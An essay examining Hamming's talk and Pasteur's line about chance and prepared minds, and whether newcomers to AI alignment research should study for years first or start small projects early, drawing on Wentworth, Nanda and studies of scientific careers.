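# Hamming's "luck favors the prepared mind" as advice for aspiring alignment researchers

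## What Hamming said about luck and preparation

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their developers and users intend. Newcomers tend to ask how long they should study before they start. They can spend a long time on courses and textbooks first, or they can attempt a small project almost at once and fill the gaps in their knowledge as they find them.

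Experienced researchers often point aspiring alignment researchers to a 1986 talk by the American mathematician Richard Hamming about how scientists come to do great work. Hamming was a pioneer of error-correcting codes, which let computers detect and fix errors in the data they store or send. He managed the computers at Los Alamos at the end of the Second World War, then spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. In 1976 he moved to the Naval Postgraduate School in California to teach.

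On 7 March 1986 Hamming spoke to about 200 staff of Bell Communications Research (Bellcore), a company formed in the break-up of AT&T. J. F. Kaiser of Bellcore transcribed the tape, and a journal later reprinted the transcript as Hamming (2008), *You and Your Research*. Hamming tried to explain why so few scientists make significant contributions. He had been asking this since Los Alamos, where he worked near Richard Feynman, Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe and, by his own account, envied them. He read biographies and asked successful colleagues how they had come to do what they did.

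Versions of Hamming's talk *You And Your Research* date back to at least 1979, according to the annotated copy on Gwern.net, and Hamming reworked the material as a chapter of his 1997 book *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*. The 1986 talk and the chapter are easy to confuse. Farnam Street quotes the chapter's reworded passage on luck in its piece about the book, but it also prints the whole chapter under the heading of the 1986 talk.

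### The argument about luck

Hamming started with the objection he met most often, that great science is all luck. He replied that the same people keep doing it. Einstein made several major contributions, and so did Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs mathematician who founded information theory. Hamming mentioned that Shannon had done other good work years earlier, some of it still secret because it concerned cryptography. The talk doesn't include this calculation, but if a major discovery fell at random to one scientist in a hundred, only about one in ten thousand would make two independent ones, and almost none would make several.

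Hamming quoted Louis Pasteur's line, "Luck favors the prepared mind." He took it to mean that luck determines which discovery a person makes, but not whether they make one. He said a prepared mind sooner or later finds something important and does it.

Hamming's example came from his own career. When he arrived at Bell Labs, he shared an office with Shannon for a while, and he was working out coding theory while Shannon was working out information theory. He admitted that this looked suspicious, since the ideas were plainly circulating at the time. But plenty of other people at Bell Labs were exposed to the same ideas, and he asked why he and Shannon were the ones who did it. The comparison is a decent one because it holds the place and period fixed, but other circumstances still differed, since nobody else had a desk next to Shannon's.

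Repeated success could also come from talent or a good job rather than preparation. Hamming did address talent. He told the story of Bill Pfann, who came to him with a vague idea about purifying materials, some equations and not much mathematics. Hamming showed him how to use the computer, and Pfann went on to collect all the prizes in his field. Hamming also thought several mathematicians at Bell Labs were far abler than he was but had produced less.

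Hamming had a weaker answer when asked about luck in getting good jobs. The last questioner of the day pointed out that he had played down luck but said little about the circumstances that took him to Chicago, Los Alamos and Bell Labs. Hamming replied that there was some luck in that, but he could not know how his life would have turned out otherwise. He added that when he met Feynman at Los Alamos, he knew Feynman would win a Nobel Prize, though not what for. This supports the view that great work depends on the person rather than the circumstances. But Hamming reported the prediction after it had come true, and it could just as well be evidence of talent as of preparation. He ended with the fairly modest claim that luck changes the odds and the individual has some definite control.

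### What a prepared mind does

In Hamming's telling, Einstein's preparation was an unsolved problem he had carried around since he was a boy. At about 12 or 14, Hamming said, Einstein wondered what a light wave would look like to someone travelling alongside it. The traveller ought to see a stationary peak, but the equations of electromagnetism do not allow one. In the book version of *You and Your Research*, Hamming said this early question prepared Einstein to understand better than others what was going on when ideas about relativity were circulating.

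Hamming said that most great scientists have between 10 and 20 important problems in mind that they do not know how to solve, and are waiting for an attack, meaning a workable way to start. When they notice that a new idea bears on one of these problems, they drop everything else and work on that problem. They can move quickly because they have already thought it through.

Hamming called a problem important if there was a reasonable way to attack it, however large or small its consequences. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would each have brought a Nobel Prize and any amount of money, but he did not count them as important because nobody had a way to attack them, and nobody at Bell Labs worked on them while he was there. A prepared scientist therefore has to know which problems would matter and keep checking whether any of them has become approachable.

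He illustrated the consequences of failing at this with a story about nuclear fission. He had remarked to a friend from Los Alamos that it was lucky the fission experiment happened in Europe when it did, since that started the American work on the bomb. The friend disagreed, saying that physicists at Berkeley already had data that would have shown them fission but were too busy building more equipment to process it. Hamming called this a horror story and warned that he could not vouch for it, so it is worth little as history. It still illustrates his point well, because the Berkeley group in the story missed fission by not looking at their data, and another year of courses or more equipment would not have helped them.

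Hamming said that most chances come to nothing even for the prepared, but he thought this did not matter much because a scientist needs only a few successes. He gave no figures, but suppose each opportunity has a 5% chance of leading to something significant. A scientist who is ready to pursue twenty of them over a career has about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰), and with fifty the chance rises to about 92%. Nobody could say beforehand which one would succeed, which is his distinction between making a particular discovery and making one at all. The calculation also explains his joke that one of the chief tricks is to live a long time. It depends on opportunities arriving at a steady rate, which was a safer assumption at Bell Labs than in most places.

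The other habit was setting time aside. From lunch on Fridays, Hamming would discuss only what he called great thoughts, such as how computers would change science or what part they would play in AT&T. He put this at 10% of his working time. Those afternoons led him to tell the company's vice presidents that the share of experiments done on computers rather than in the laboratory would rise from one in ten to nine in ten. He also realized that he was spending his weeks working in a different direction from where he thought the important work was.

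In the book, Hamming used a drunken sailor to explain the value of keeping to a direction. If the sailor takes each step in a random direction, his average distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. If he keeps roughly to one direction, it grows in proportion to the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, he would be about 100 paces away in the first case and close to 10,000 in the second, for the same effort.

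Hamming made a similar point about office doors. People who kept theirs shut got more done that day and the next, but ten years later they seemed to be working on slightly the wrong problems, because they had missed the interruptions through which people learn what matters. He called this a correlation and said he could not prove which caused which.

Near the end of the talk, Hamming reported that most people who had done first-class work thought it worth the struggle. He admitted that this was "a biased sample", since he had never dared to ask the people who had not done great work. He was talking only about whether the effort is worthwhile, but his claims about preparation have much the same weakness, because he drew most of them from the lives of people who succeeded. Somebody may have kept fifteen good problems in mind for thirty years without finding a way to attack any of them, and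 Hamming would have had no biography of that person to read.

Hamming made one comparison that included people who did not become famous. For a while he ate lunch with the Bell Labs chemists. He asked them what the important problems in their field were, then which of them they were working on, and, if the answer was none, why they were at Bell Labs. They stopped welcoming him. Months later, one of them, Dave McCall, told him that he had thought about the question all summer but had not changed his research. McCall soon became head of the department and eventually a member of the National Academy of Engineering, while Hamming never heard of the others again. The summer of thinking may have helped McCall, or perhaps a chemist who took such a question seriously would have become department head anyway.

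### The man who read too much

Hamming addressed how long to study most directly in the discussion after his talk, when someone asked how much effort should go into library work. He said it depends on the field, then described a very smart colleague at Bell Labs who was always in the library and had read everything. Anyone who needed references went to him. Hamming concluded that no effect would ever be named after this man, and by 1986 the man had retired and none had been. In Hamming's judgement he "read too much", though he had been valuable and had written some very good articles for the *Physical Review*.

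His reason was that people who constantly read what others have done come to think the way the others thought. He advised getting the problem reasonably clear, then refusing to look at any answers until you have thought through how you would solve it and how you might change it slightly to make it the right problem. He still thought researchers had to keep up with their reading to know what is going on and what is possible, but he said that how they read matters rather than how much, and that they should read more to find problems than to find solutions.

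This evidence comes from one man, who set a very high bar for success (most good scientists never have an effect named after them). Hamming followed his own advice to the point of stubbornness. Once error-correcting codes were well launched, he stopped reading papers on them to force himself to work on something new. He thought researchers should change fields about every seven years and accept that they would "start over as a baby" each time.

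Hamming still valued learning. He compared knowledge to compound interest, and he thought Bell Labs was so productive after the war partly because the war had forced its scientists to learn things they had not wanted to learn, which they could then use. But he distrusted reading the solution before trying the problem. A beginner can follow that advice in the first month or the fifth year, so it does not set a length of study, though it does count against a plan to read the whole literature before starting to think.

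### What Pasteur said

Hamming quoted the common English version of Pasteur's line, which is looser than the French. The original is "dans les champs de l'observation le hasard ne favorise que les esprits préparés", or "in the fields of observation chance favours only prepared minds" (Pasteur, 1939, *Œuvres de Pasteur*, vol. 7). Pasteur said it in a speech at Douai on 7 December 1854, at a ceremony for the new science faculty he was about to open in nearby Lille and a new faculty of letters in Douai. The speech is often called the Lille address.

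The English version drops the restriction to observation and the word "only". Pasteur was talking about people who watch nature and see something unexpected, and his claim does not obviously extend to proving theorems or choosing a career. By including "only", he made preparation necessary for a chance discovery, but he did not claim that it guarantees one. Hamming's claim that the prepared mind sooner or later finds something important is stronger, and Pasteur's sentence cannot support it.

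Pasteur's example in the speech was Hans Christian Oersted, who was holding a copper wire connected to a battery when he saw a magnetised needle on his table swing round. (Pasteur called him a Swede and dated the event to 1822, but Oersted was Danish and it happened in 1820.) Pasteur made the remark about chance as an aside while telling this story, to answer listeners who might say Oersted just got lucky. He was mainly defending research with no immediate use, and he pointed out that the discovery had led to the electric telegraph within about twenty years.

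Pasteur thought students should prepare by doing experiments themselves. Earlier in the speech, he praised a reform that would let them use the faculty's laboratories, for a small annual fee, to repeat the main experiments they had previously only watched in lectures. He said he knew no better way to interest a young man than to hand him a potato and have him turn it into sugar, the sugar into alcohol, and the alcohol into ether and vinegar. Students would no more forget such work, he said, than a traveller forgets a country he has visited.

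Pasteur wanted students to study theory as well as learn by doing. He called theory the mother of practice, and right after the Oersted story he said there was no need to insist further that the sciences must begin with serious theoretical study. The practice he had in mind was repeating known experiments rather than doing original research. A year later, reporting on the faculty's first sessions, he told the people of Lille that such laboratory classes would never by themselves produce physicists or chemists, though they would teach sound habits of observation. Pasteur's remarks support reading the quotation as "study first" better than Hamming's do.

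### How the talk reached alignment researchers

The talk came into alignment advice partly through the wider field of machine learning. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote a guide for the company's Fellows programme in December 2017 and posted it publicly just over two years later. *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (Schulman, 2020) recommends two essays to read beforehand and lists Hamming's talk first. The guide echoes Hamming. Schulman thinks that very smart, hard-working people fail to do great research mainly because they work on unimportant problems, and his last line urges readers to go and do great research, much as Hamming's closing line did. The guide is for machine learning researchers in general and does not discuss alignment.

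*ML Safety Research Advice* (Gabe M, 2024), by Gabriel Mukobi, is closer to the subject, since it covers machine learning research that might help AI safety. In a section on striving for greatness, Mukobi recommends the 6 June 1995 version of the talk. Mukobi listens to it every few months and describes it as mundane-sounding advice that many people lack the discipline to follow. Mukobi also warns newcomers against studying too much, so at least this admirer of Hamming does not take him to be recommending a long apprenticeship.

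The most widely repeated part of the talk is the question that made Hamming unwelcome at the chemists' lunch table. *Hamming Questions for Project Planning* explains that the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, turned it into an exercise about the most important problems in a person's life. LessWrong, a forum where much alignment discussion happens, lists posts from 2019 onwards under the heading *Hamming Questions*. One is by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has also written a study guide for newcomers. In *Research Hamming Questions*, Wentworth (2022) quotes the lunch-table exchange and Hamming's warning that people who avoid important problems are unlikely to do important work.

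A few months later, Wentworth applied the idea to alignment. *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (johnswentworth, 2022) includes the principle of tackling the "Hamming Problems" rather than avoiding them. The most common failure Wentworth sees among alignment researchers is looking for clever ways around the hard parts, such as planning to hand them to some future AI. Hamming might also have asked whether anyone has a way to attack the hard parts. By his definition, a hard problem that nobody can start on is like antigravity, worth keeping in mind but not yet worth a week's work. Alignment researchers disagree about whether the hard parts of alignment are like that, and the answer affects what a newcomer should prepare for.

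Alignment writers rarely repeat Hamming's line about the prepared mind, which he took from Pasteur. Schulman and Mukobi both recommend the talk, but neither quotes the line, and alignment texts that use it to urge long study are hard to find. They borrow Hamming's other ideas much more often, above all his question about important problems.

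## The case for long study before research

Wentworth makes the strongest case for long study. He thinks the hard parts of alignment have attacks, in Hamming's sense, but that people need to know a lot of mathematics and science to see them. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), the host, Daniel Filan, said that Wentworth focuses on formalizing abstraction, which is theoretical work. Wentworth's advice is meant for people who want to do the same sort of research.

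### A large stock of tools

Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) begins with a warning that alignment researchers give wildly different advice about entering the field, and that each tends to recommend the path they took. He expected most of them to disagree with his advice to study a lot.

His reasoning rests on a distinction he drew earlier the same year, in *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand* (2021), between problems people basically understand and problems they don't. The first kind includes building bridges and satellites, even though the work takes many specialists, and the second includes curing cancer and explaining how neural networks work. He argues that if a field's existing tools were enough for a problem, people would already understand it. The missing tools therefore probably have to come from other fields, and may well come from one that does not look relevant.

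This is why he prefers breadth to depth. A student learns a subject's questions and methods in the first one or two encounters with it, and further study adds less. A student who forgets the details still knows there is something to look up.

The long list of subjects starts with roughly what a demanding science university might require of everyone, then adds those of an imaginary degree in alignment, including causal models, information theory, game theory and control theory. It includes biology and economics because cells and markets are existing systems that behave somewhat like agents. Linear algebra alone took Wentworth three textbooks and four courses, including two on linear systems. He had used it the day before writing to restate a question about abstraction as an eigenvalue problem.

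Courses seldom teach students to carry a method from one field to another, so he recommends that they practise this on their own. Like Hamming, he suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind, and he adds that students should try each new method on one of them. The problems also help students choose what to learn, since some very general mathematics does not help with any of them. He also advises students to look for systems they could not model even in principle, then study whichever field would let them do so.

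The argument from missing tools is plausible but not conclusive. A problem can also stay unsolved because few people have worked on it, because the experiments are too expensive, or because it needs an idea that no field has had yet. Alignment is a young field, so too few people could easily be the reason, and that would favor getting more people working on the problem sooner.

### Why he thinks early starters go wrong

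By the end of 2024 Wentworth was more pessimistic. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post-mortem published on 26 December, he compared most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. He took this view as given and said he was not trying to persuade people who disagreed.

Wentworth explained how this happens with some invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its reports are hard to check. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a judge. He produces some small results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. Bob stays in the field, although Wentworth thinks he has made no progress on anything that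 matters for survival.

A third newcomer, Carol, reaches the problem that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders for a few seconds whether anyone could solve this without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Wentworth thinks she comes up with her reasons for switching afterwards, and that if someone argued her out of one, she would just find another.

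If he is right, people who start research early lose more than a few months. Beginners choose problems they can already make progress on, and the encouragement they get for that progress keeps them working on those problems.

His remedy is to find people who can see where to start on the hard parts of the problem. In his experience, physicists often can as soon as they understand those parts. He said the work takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a "physics postdoc", a researcher in the first few years after a doctorate. He did not require the degree itself, and has only an undergraduate degree, but he said a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, does not give the same general technical skill. He had tried training people who lacked the background and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study.

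His evidence is mostly his impression of people he has met. He said that at the ILLIAD conference he saw people who had ways to approach the core problems and were making progress, but he gave no examples of that progress. A theory conference would mainly attract people who already thought they had an approach, so it is hard to tell whether their training gave them one.

### The course advice to upskill

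AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, gave newcomers to the field similar advice in its 2022 careers reading. The reading opens with an excerpt from Gleave's *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, which says that learning to direct machine learning research, or to do theory, tends to take a long time and involves working with experienced researchers. The course then advises, "When in doubt, prioritize upskilling", because more skilled researchers do much more valuable work, so having less impact in the early years is generally fine. It also considers alignment and machine learning unusually meritocratic, so skilled people can do well without credentials.

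Long study before research makes sense only if a student is confident that they won't drift away from their current intentions. Suppose a student has a 10% chance each year of losing interest in alignment. After five years of study, there is a 59% chance that they still want to work on it, so the study would have to make their later work about 1.7 times as valuable to make up for that risk, and more if we count what they could have done in the meantime. The 10% is invented, but students can substitute their own number.

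The course also uses "upskilling" to mean more than reading textbooks for several years. Its suggested next steps include taking programming and machine learning courses, replicating papers, writing informal reviews, and applying for research internships and doctorates. Someone who followed the whole list would be doing some research fairly soon.

### Compound interest

Hamming's best argument for working harder is his comparison of knowledge to compound interest. A few years after joining Bell Labs, he discovered that the mathematician John Tukey, who seemed to know far more than he did, was slightly younger. He asked his department head, Hendrik Bode, how this was possible. Bode replied that Hamming would be surprised how much he would know if he had worked as hard as Tukey for that many years. Hamming concluded that if two people have about the same ability and one works 10% more, that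 person will produce more than twice as much.

The figure of double the productivity for 10% more effort is much too high for any ordinary career. Suppose a person's productivity grows exponentially with the effort they have put in, and that normal effort multiplies it by G over a career. Someone who puts in 10% more effort multiplies it by G^1.1, so they finish G^0.1 times as productive as someone who puts in normal effort. For G^0.1 to equal 2, G must be 2^10, or 1,024, which means productivity would have to double every four years over a forty-year career.

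| Growth in productivity over the career | Gain in final productivity from 10% more effort |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 12% |
| 10-fold | 26% |
| 100-fold | 58% |
| 1,024-fold | 100% |

Actual growth seems to be near the top of the table. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues found in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016) that the number of papers high-impact physicists publish each year rises almost threefold during their careers. At that rate, 10% more effort would raise final productivity by about 12%, or about 23% if the longer hours also produce 10% more work directly. Papers are a crude measure, and Hamming cared more about the importance of work than its quantity, but he offered no other measure and declined to name a rate of interest.

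A weaker version of the claim is defensible. What people learn early helps them learn more later, so the harder worker's lead widens with time, and an hour of learning is worth more at 22 than at 52. But people also learn from doing research, so this compounding favours study first only if a beginner learns more from a year of courses than from a year of attempted research. That is still disputed.

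Hamming's extra work was study, which he did alongside his research. In a 1995 version of the talk, he said he had chosen to become a book review editor so that a book would always be on his coffee table waiting for a review. He would put a finished review aside for about a week, then ask whether it really digested the book. If it didn't, he went back to the book or wrote a better review. He gave up reading magazines, apart from the jokes in *The New Yorker*. He also warned that effort can be misapplied, since many of his friends at Bell Labs worked at least as hard as he did but accomplished less.

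### Inventors are starting later

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. People can respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly, and both make each individual less able to innovate. In a large data set of inventors, Jones found that age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork had all increased over time.

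This fits the view that research now takes more preparation than it used to. But the comparison between fields is awkward for Wentworth. Inventors in areas with a deeper body of knowledge specialised more and worked more in teams, but they first invented at about the same age as inventors elsewhere, which Jones found surprising. They seem to have dealt with having more to learn by narrowing their expertise, whereas Wentworth recommends broadening it. His advice could still suit alignment, which has little established knowledge to specialise in. By Jones's reasoning, though, that should let a newcomer reach the frontier quickly, unless the knowledge they need is scattered across other fields.

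Long preparation can also shorten a researcher's productive career. Jones (2010) found in *Age and Great Invention* that innovators who start later do not make up for it by being more productive after early middle age, and that the pattern of their early careers closely follows the age at which they finish their doctorates. The loss is greater if raw ability peaks in youth.

More recent funding figures suggest the delay has continued. Clancy, in *age and the impact of innovations*, reports that young scientists' share of the main research grants from the US National Institutes of Health fell from 18% in 1983 to about 3% in 2010, and that the age at which scientists win their first grant kept rising through 2020. Competition for money could explain much of this, even if researchers don't need more knowledge than before. Neither the grant figures nor Jones's trends compare people who studied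 longer with similar people who started sooner, which is the comparison a newcomer would want.

### Luck and the Q factor

Sinatra and colleagues tested Hamming's starting point, that great work is not all luck. They mainly studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years in the *Physical Review* journals, and measured a paper's impact by its citations after ten years. They also checked the results in six other disciplines, including biology and economics.

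Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn published his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire. Scientists tend to publish their most-cited paper in the first twenty years of their careers, but only because they publish more papers then. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers, the timing of the most-cited paper looked the same as in the real careers.

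Some scientists did consistently better than others, so the data did not fit a model in which all scientists have the same chance of success with each paper and productive ones just write more papers. Sinatra and colleagues described the impact of each paper as Q × p, where p is the luck of the project and Q is a number specific to the scientist. Three physicists who had each written about 100 papers had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. Q depends on the average of the logarithms of all the scientist's citation counts, so one famous paper barely changes it.

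Luck still matters more for any single paper. By the study's estimates, the variance of log p is 0.93 and that of log Q is 0.21, so roughly four-fifths of the variation in log citations comes from luck. But the effect of Q adds up over a career. A scientist with a Q of 10 and 100 papers can expect the best of them to get about 250 citations, against about 30 for someone with a Q of 1.2. Writing twice as many papers would add more than 50 citations to the first scientist's best paper and only about seven to the second's. This is good support for Hamming's argument from repeated success.

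Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q, a measure of how well a scientist turns projects into highly cited papers, for the first and second halves of the output of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers each. For 95.1% of them, the difference was no bigger than chance would produce. If reading and thinking through a career made people better at choosing or developing projects, Q should rise, and it generally doesn't. The result therefore doesn't support preparation as the cause of a high Q, and it counts equally against the idea that scientists get steadily better by doing research.

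Years of study before the first paper could still matter, because Q can be measured only after someone has published. Sinatra and colleagues say the effect of education on Q "remains unknown". Their data also leave out people who quit science after a few papers, whose careers might have been the best evidence about starting unprepared.

*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found the same random timing of the biggest hit, and also found that one-hit wonders in music and film typically have low Q. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) modified the model so that a person's Q rises for a period. The modified model allows people to improve, at least for a while, but does not link the rise to earlier study.

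*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) raises a more basic challenge, arguing that the findings may not require a talent factor. In an older model, scientists writing a paper cite a few earlier papers at random and copy some of their references, so papers that already have citations collect more. That model contradicted the data, but an upgraded version could explain them. If so, a run of highly cited papers is weaker evidence of ability than Hamming would have thought, and even weaker evidence of preparation.

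### Is technical knowledge the scarce thing?

Some readers of Wentworth's post-mortem doubted that the hard parts of alignment require a physicist's skills. One argued that they instead require unusual judgement, including the ability to produce new ideas and work out for yourself what makes sense, and a willingness to stay confused for years. This reader pointed out that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to the special theory. Another reader replied that plenty of people may be just as obsessed and get nowhere, which is also a problem with Hamming's biographies.

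Wentworth answered that he had chosen physicists mainly for how much applied mathematics they know, and less for their raw intelligence. He said people usually get started on a problem by noticing that it resembles something they already know about and borrowing the tools that work there. He thought self-study could supply most of this knowledge, and that people who try it mostly fail because they lose motivation. He suggested practicing on unfamiliar problems that are interesting and preferably outside AI.

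Hamming does not think textbooks are enough. Students know that somebody has already solved the exercises, and they can get very good at them without learning what to do when they lack that assurance. If judgement is the scarcer skill, a fifth year of courses may do little to improve it.

Readers of the *Study Guide* had more practical complaints. One said the list was too long for anyone to cover in a reasonable time and that newcomers should find mentors who could tell them what they each needed to learn. Another recommended studying one or two small topics in great depth, because going far beyond the basics had changed how that reader saw whole subjects. Wentworth estimated that most of the material had taken him five or six years, starting in high school, and doubted that better planning could save more than a year or two. He had also covered far more in college than most people he knew,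 so others might need longer. Four years later, one reader reported having studied much the same material and found it very useful for modelling the world, but didn't yet know whether it would help improve the world.

Wentworth told readers "you absolutely do not need to study all of this". Each subject gives a researcher a few more ideas to draw on, and he did not expect everything to fall into place after the last one. He studied most of the list because it bore on problems that interested him at the time, and he learned the methods by trying them on those problems. He was therefore already thinking about research problems during his years of study.

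## The case for starting research early

Many alignment researchers think a newcomer should attempt research within weeks or months, then learn most things when a project requires them. Most of these researchers do empirical alignment work, running experiments on existing AI models, and their advice is mainly for people who want to do the same.

### How much a beginner needs to know

Deep learning is the method behind today's leading AI systems. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo (2023) told people from physics and mathematics that it is a much shallower field than theirs and that first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin research on it. People from these fields often assume they must master the theory first. Ngo considered coding a much more important prerequisite than mathematics. Wentworth gives nearly the opposite advice, as he values physicists for the mathematics they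 bring.

In a 2024 guide, Mukobi warns against too much study and advises taking one or two machine learning classes, then doing many manageable projects with a good mentor or talented collaborators. Mukobi says it is easy to keep taking classes, but people learn more of the practical skills from real projects. The guide includes a 12-hour crash course for readers who already know some coding, calculus and linear algebra.

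In *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (2022), Akash and Thomas Larsen estimated that working through Wentworth's study guide or a similar list normally takes several years, but that a newcomer can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in about six months to a year. They want everyone to learn linear algebra, basic machine learning, probability and the differentiation part of multivariable calculus very well. They think anything else can wait until alignment work requires it.

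That estimate is plausible for such a young field. But the frontier here means what existing researchers know, and Wentworth thinks most of them lack the tools for the hard problems, so he could accept the estimate and still recommend years of study.

A researcher at Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, gives similar advice in *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, which was online by May 2025. The researcher thinks that spending three to six months only on upskilling is usually inefficient, because people can start on plenty of accessible problems within half an hour and learn from the work what they need to study. The researcher makes an exception for people who can't program, who should learn that first. BlueDot Impact's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?*, written for graduates of a 30-hour course, similarly says that readers should at least be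 able to write basic functions and loops and debug their own errors.

People who give this advice may underrate how much their own training helped them. The Timaeus researcher has a doctorate in combinatorics and spent a couple of years as a software engineer, so learning along the way was probably easier than it would be for many readers.

### A month of basics, then projects

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has written the most detailed schedule. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to understand AI models by studying their internal workings. In an earlier guide, Nanda and Smith wrote that people "wildly overestimate" the core skills they need. Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, last updated in September 2025, divides the time as follows:

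| Stage | Time | What the newcomer does |
|---|---|---|
| Basics | One month at most | Learns the main techniques, codes a small language model from scratch and reads a few papers |
| Mini-projects | Two to four weeks | Does throwaway projects of one to five days each |
| Larger projects | From then on | Works in sprints of one to two weeks, and changes project after each unless it is going very well |

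Someone who followed this schedule for six months would spend at most one month on the basics. The schedule assumes basic Python and some introductory machine learning, so a complete beginner would need longer. Nanda warns academic types in particular against spending months reading papers before they write any code.

Nanda orders research skills by how quickly a learner gets feedback on them. Feedback on debugging an experiment comes within minutes or hours. It takes weeks to learn whether abandoning a direction was right, and months to learn whether one can come up with good research ideas, which he calls the core of research taste. In half a year, a learner might run hundreds of experiments but test only a handful of ideas. He therefore tells beginners to ignore taste at first and get their ideas from a mentor or by extending a published paper.

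This seems to me the best argument for starting early.

Few courses let students choose a research question and find out months later whether it was a good one, so the main way to get more practice is to start research sooner.

Nanda also recommends small projects for choosing a field. When a reader asked how long to spend comparing research areas before learning the basics of one, Nanda replied that a weekend project would probably teach people more about whether the work suits them than a lot of reading and thinking. He said a common trap is to spend all one's time looking for the best thing to do and forget to do anything. The reader recognised the trap, having followed links from one piece of advice to another and changed plans each time.

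Nanda credits luck far more readily than Hamming does. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said his success was mostly luck. He was 26 and had no doctorate, and he joked that the most important thing had been not wasting five years on one. He had entered interpretability when it was tiny but exciting, and he said newcomers to a fast-growing field can quickly become some of its most experienced people, whether or not they are especially good. He took over the DeepMind team because its lead stepped down a few months after he joined.

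Hamming mostly discussed how to be ready when an opportunity comes. Nanda also advises people to attract more opportunities by getting to know others and saying yes to things, which he calls increasing their "luck surface area." This is easier for someone already in the field. But Nanda's own timing is hard to copy. By 2025 hundreds of people were contributing to interpretability, so a newcomer could no longer become one of its veterans in a year or two.

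### The risks of reading first

Akash and Larsen think that reading everything first can make newcomers less original, because knowing the literature makes it harder to ignore other people's ways of framing the problem. Hamming distrusted the library for much the same reason. Akash and Larsen suggest writing down naive hypotheses before reading everything.

Their example is the division of alignment into "outer" alignment, giving an AI system the right objective, and "inner" alignment, making sure the system adopts it. New researchers hear of this division and start work on one half, without realising that it is only one way to look at the problem.

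They also worry that upskilling can become an end in itself. Some newcomers study machine learning without knowing which alignment problems they hope to apply it to, how long to spend, or how they would know to stop. This is an objection to aimless study more than to long study. Akash and Larsen make the same complaint about people who begin projects of three months or more without a clear idea of how the work would help.

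Reading can also go out of date. Nanda says interpretability has fads, which are popular for a year or so before researchers find their limits and move on. People catching up from the literature may not notice that a fad has ended, and he often sees newcomers working on topics he no longer considers productive, such as small models trained on artificial mathematical tasks, an area he contributed to. A two-year reading plan could easily outlast a fad. The problem affects a plan to read recent papers much more than it affects Wentworth's list, because linear algebra and probability will not date in this way.

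Papers can also be wrong. In a December 2022 post from *(Lawrence's) Reflections on Research*, Lawrence Chan urges machine learning researchers to "touch reality" as soon as possible, by which he means checking their beliefs by running experiments or, less often, proving theorems. Writing code counts only if the results could show that the researcher was mistaken.

Chan learned this from a project at CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley. The project relied on Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to estimate the uncertainty in their predictions. Recent papers by eminent professors had made them look promising, but several months of work came to nothing. A research engineer later found that many of these methods, including the one Chan had used, often failed on simple test problems with only four dimensions. Chan thinks trying such problems at the start would have saved a lot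 of effort, and reading more of the same papers would not have helped.

Quick tests can also mislead. Scott Emmons replied to Chan that improvements to deep learning methods often work on toy examples and then fail on realistic ones. For that kind of project, he recommended testing the idea on varied, complex tasks and spending almost no time on toy experiments.

### How failed attempts prepare the mind

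Psychologists have tried to explain how preparation lets people use a chance clue. Colleen Seifert and four colleagues proposed a "prepared-mind hypothesis" in 1995, and Seifert describes a version of it in *How Impasse Leads to Insight* (2024).

In this account, a person gets stuck on a problem and, by thinking about why their attempts failed, works out what a solution would need, such as a missing piece of information or a particular kind of tool. They store this description in memory along with the unsolved problem. Later, perhaps while doing something unrelated, they come across something that fits the description, and it reminds them of the problem. This feels like a flash of insight, but the reminder comes from ordinary memory. The hard thinking lies in analyzing the failed attempts beforehand and, afterward, in working out why the thing reminded them of the problem and turning it into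 a solution.

If this is right, reading about a technique will remind a student of a problem it could solve only if they have already got stuck on that problem. That favours attempting problems early. But the student must also come across the technique, which may belong to a subject they would meet only by studying. The theory therefore fits Wentworth's habit of keeping hard problems in mind during years of broad study about as well as it fits Nanda's one month of basics.

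Patalano and Seifert (1994), in *Memory for impasses during problem solving*, tested one part of the process, whether people remember problems they failed to solve. They gave people the same amount of time for each of a set of word problems, then asked them to recall as many as they could. In the first experiment, people solved most of the problems and remembered the unsolved ones better. Two further experiments varied the difficulty, and the results depended on how many problems people solved.

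The two psychologists had earlier found that when an experimenter interrupted people partway through some problems, they remembered those problems less well than the ones they completed, but they had also spent less time on them. When everyone had equal time and could give up on problems they couldn't solve, they remembered the unsolved ones better. A problem may therefore need a serious attempt before failure makes it memorable.

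These experiments used short word problems and measured only recall, so they do not show that people later use what they remember. They also give some reason to doubt that a beginner who fails at almost everything will remember each failure well. A beginner could keep a written list of unsolved problems instead of relying on memory.

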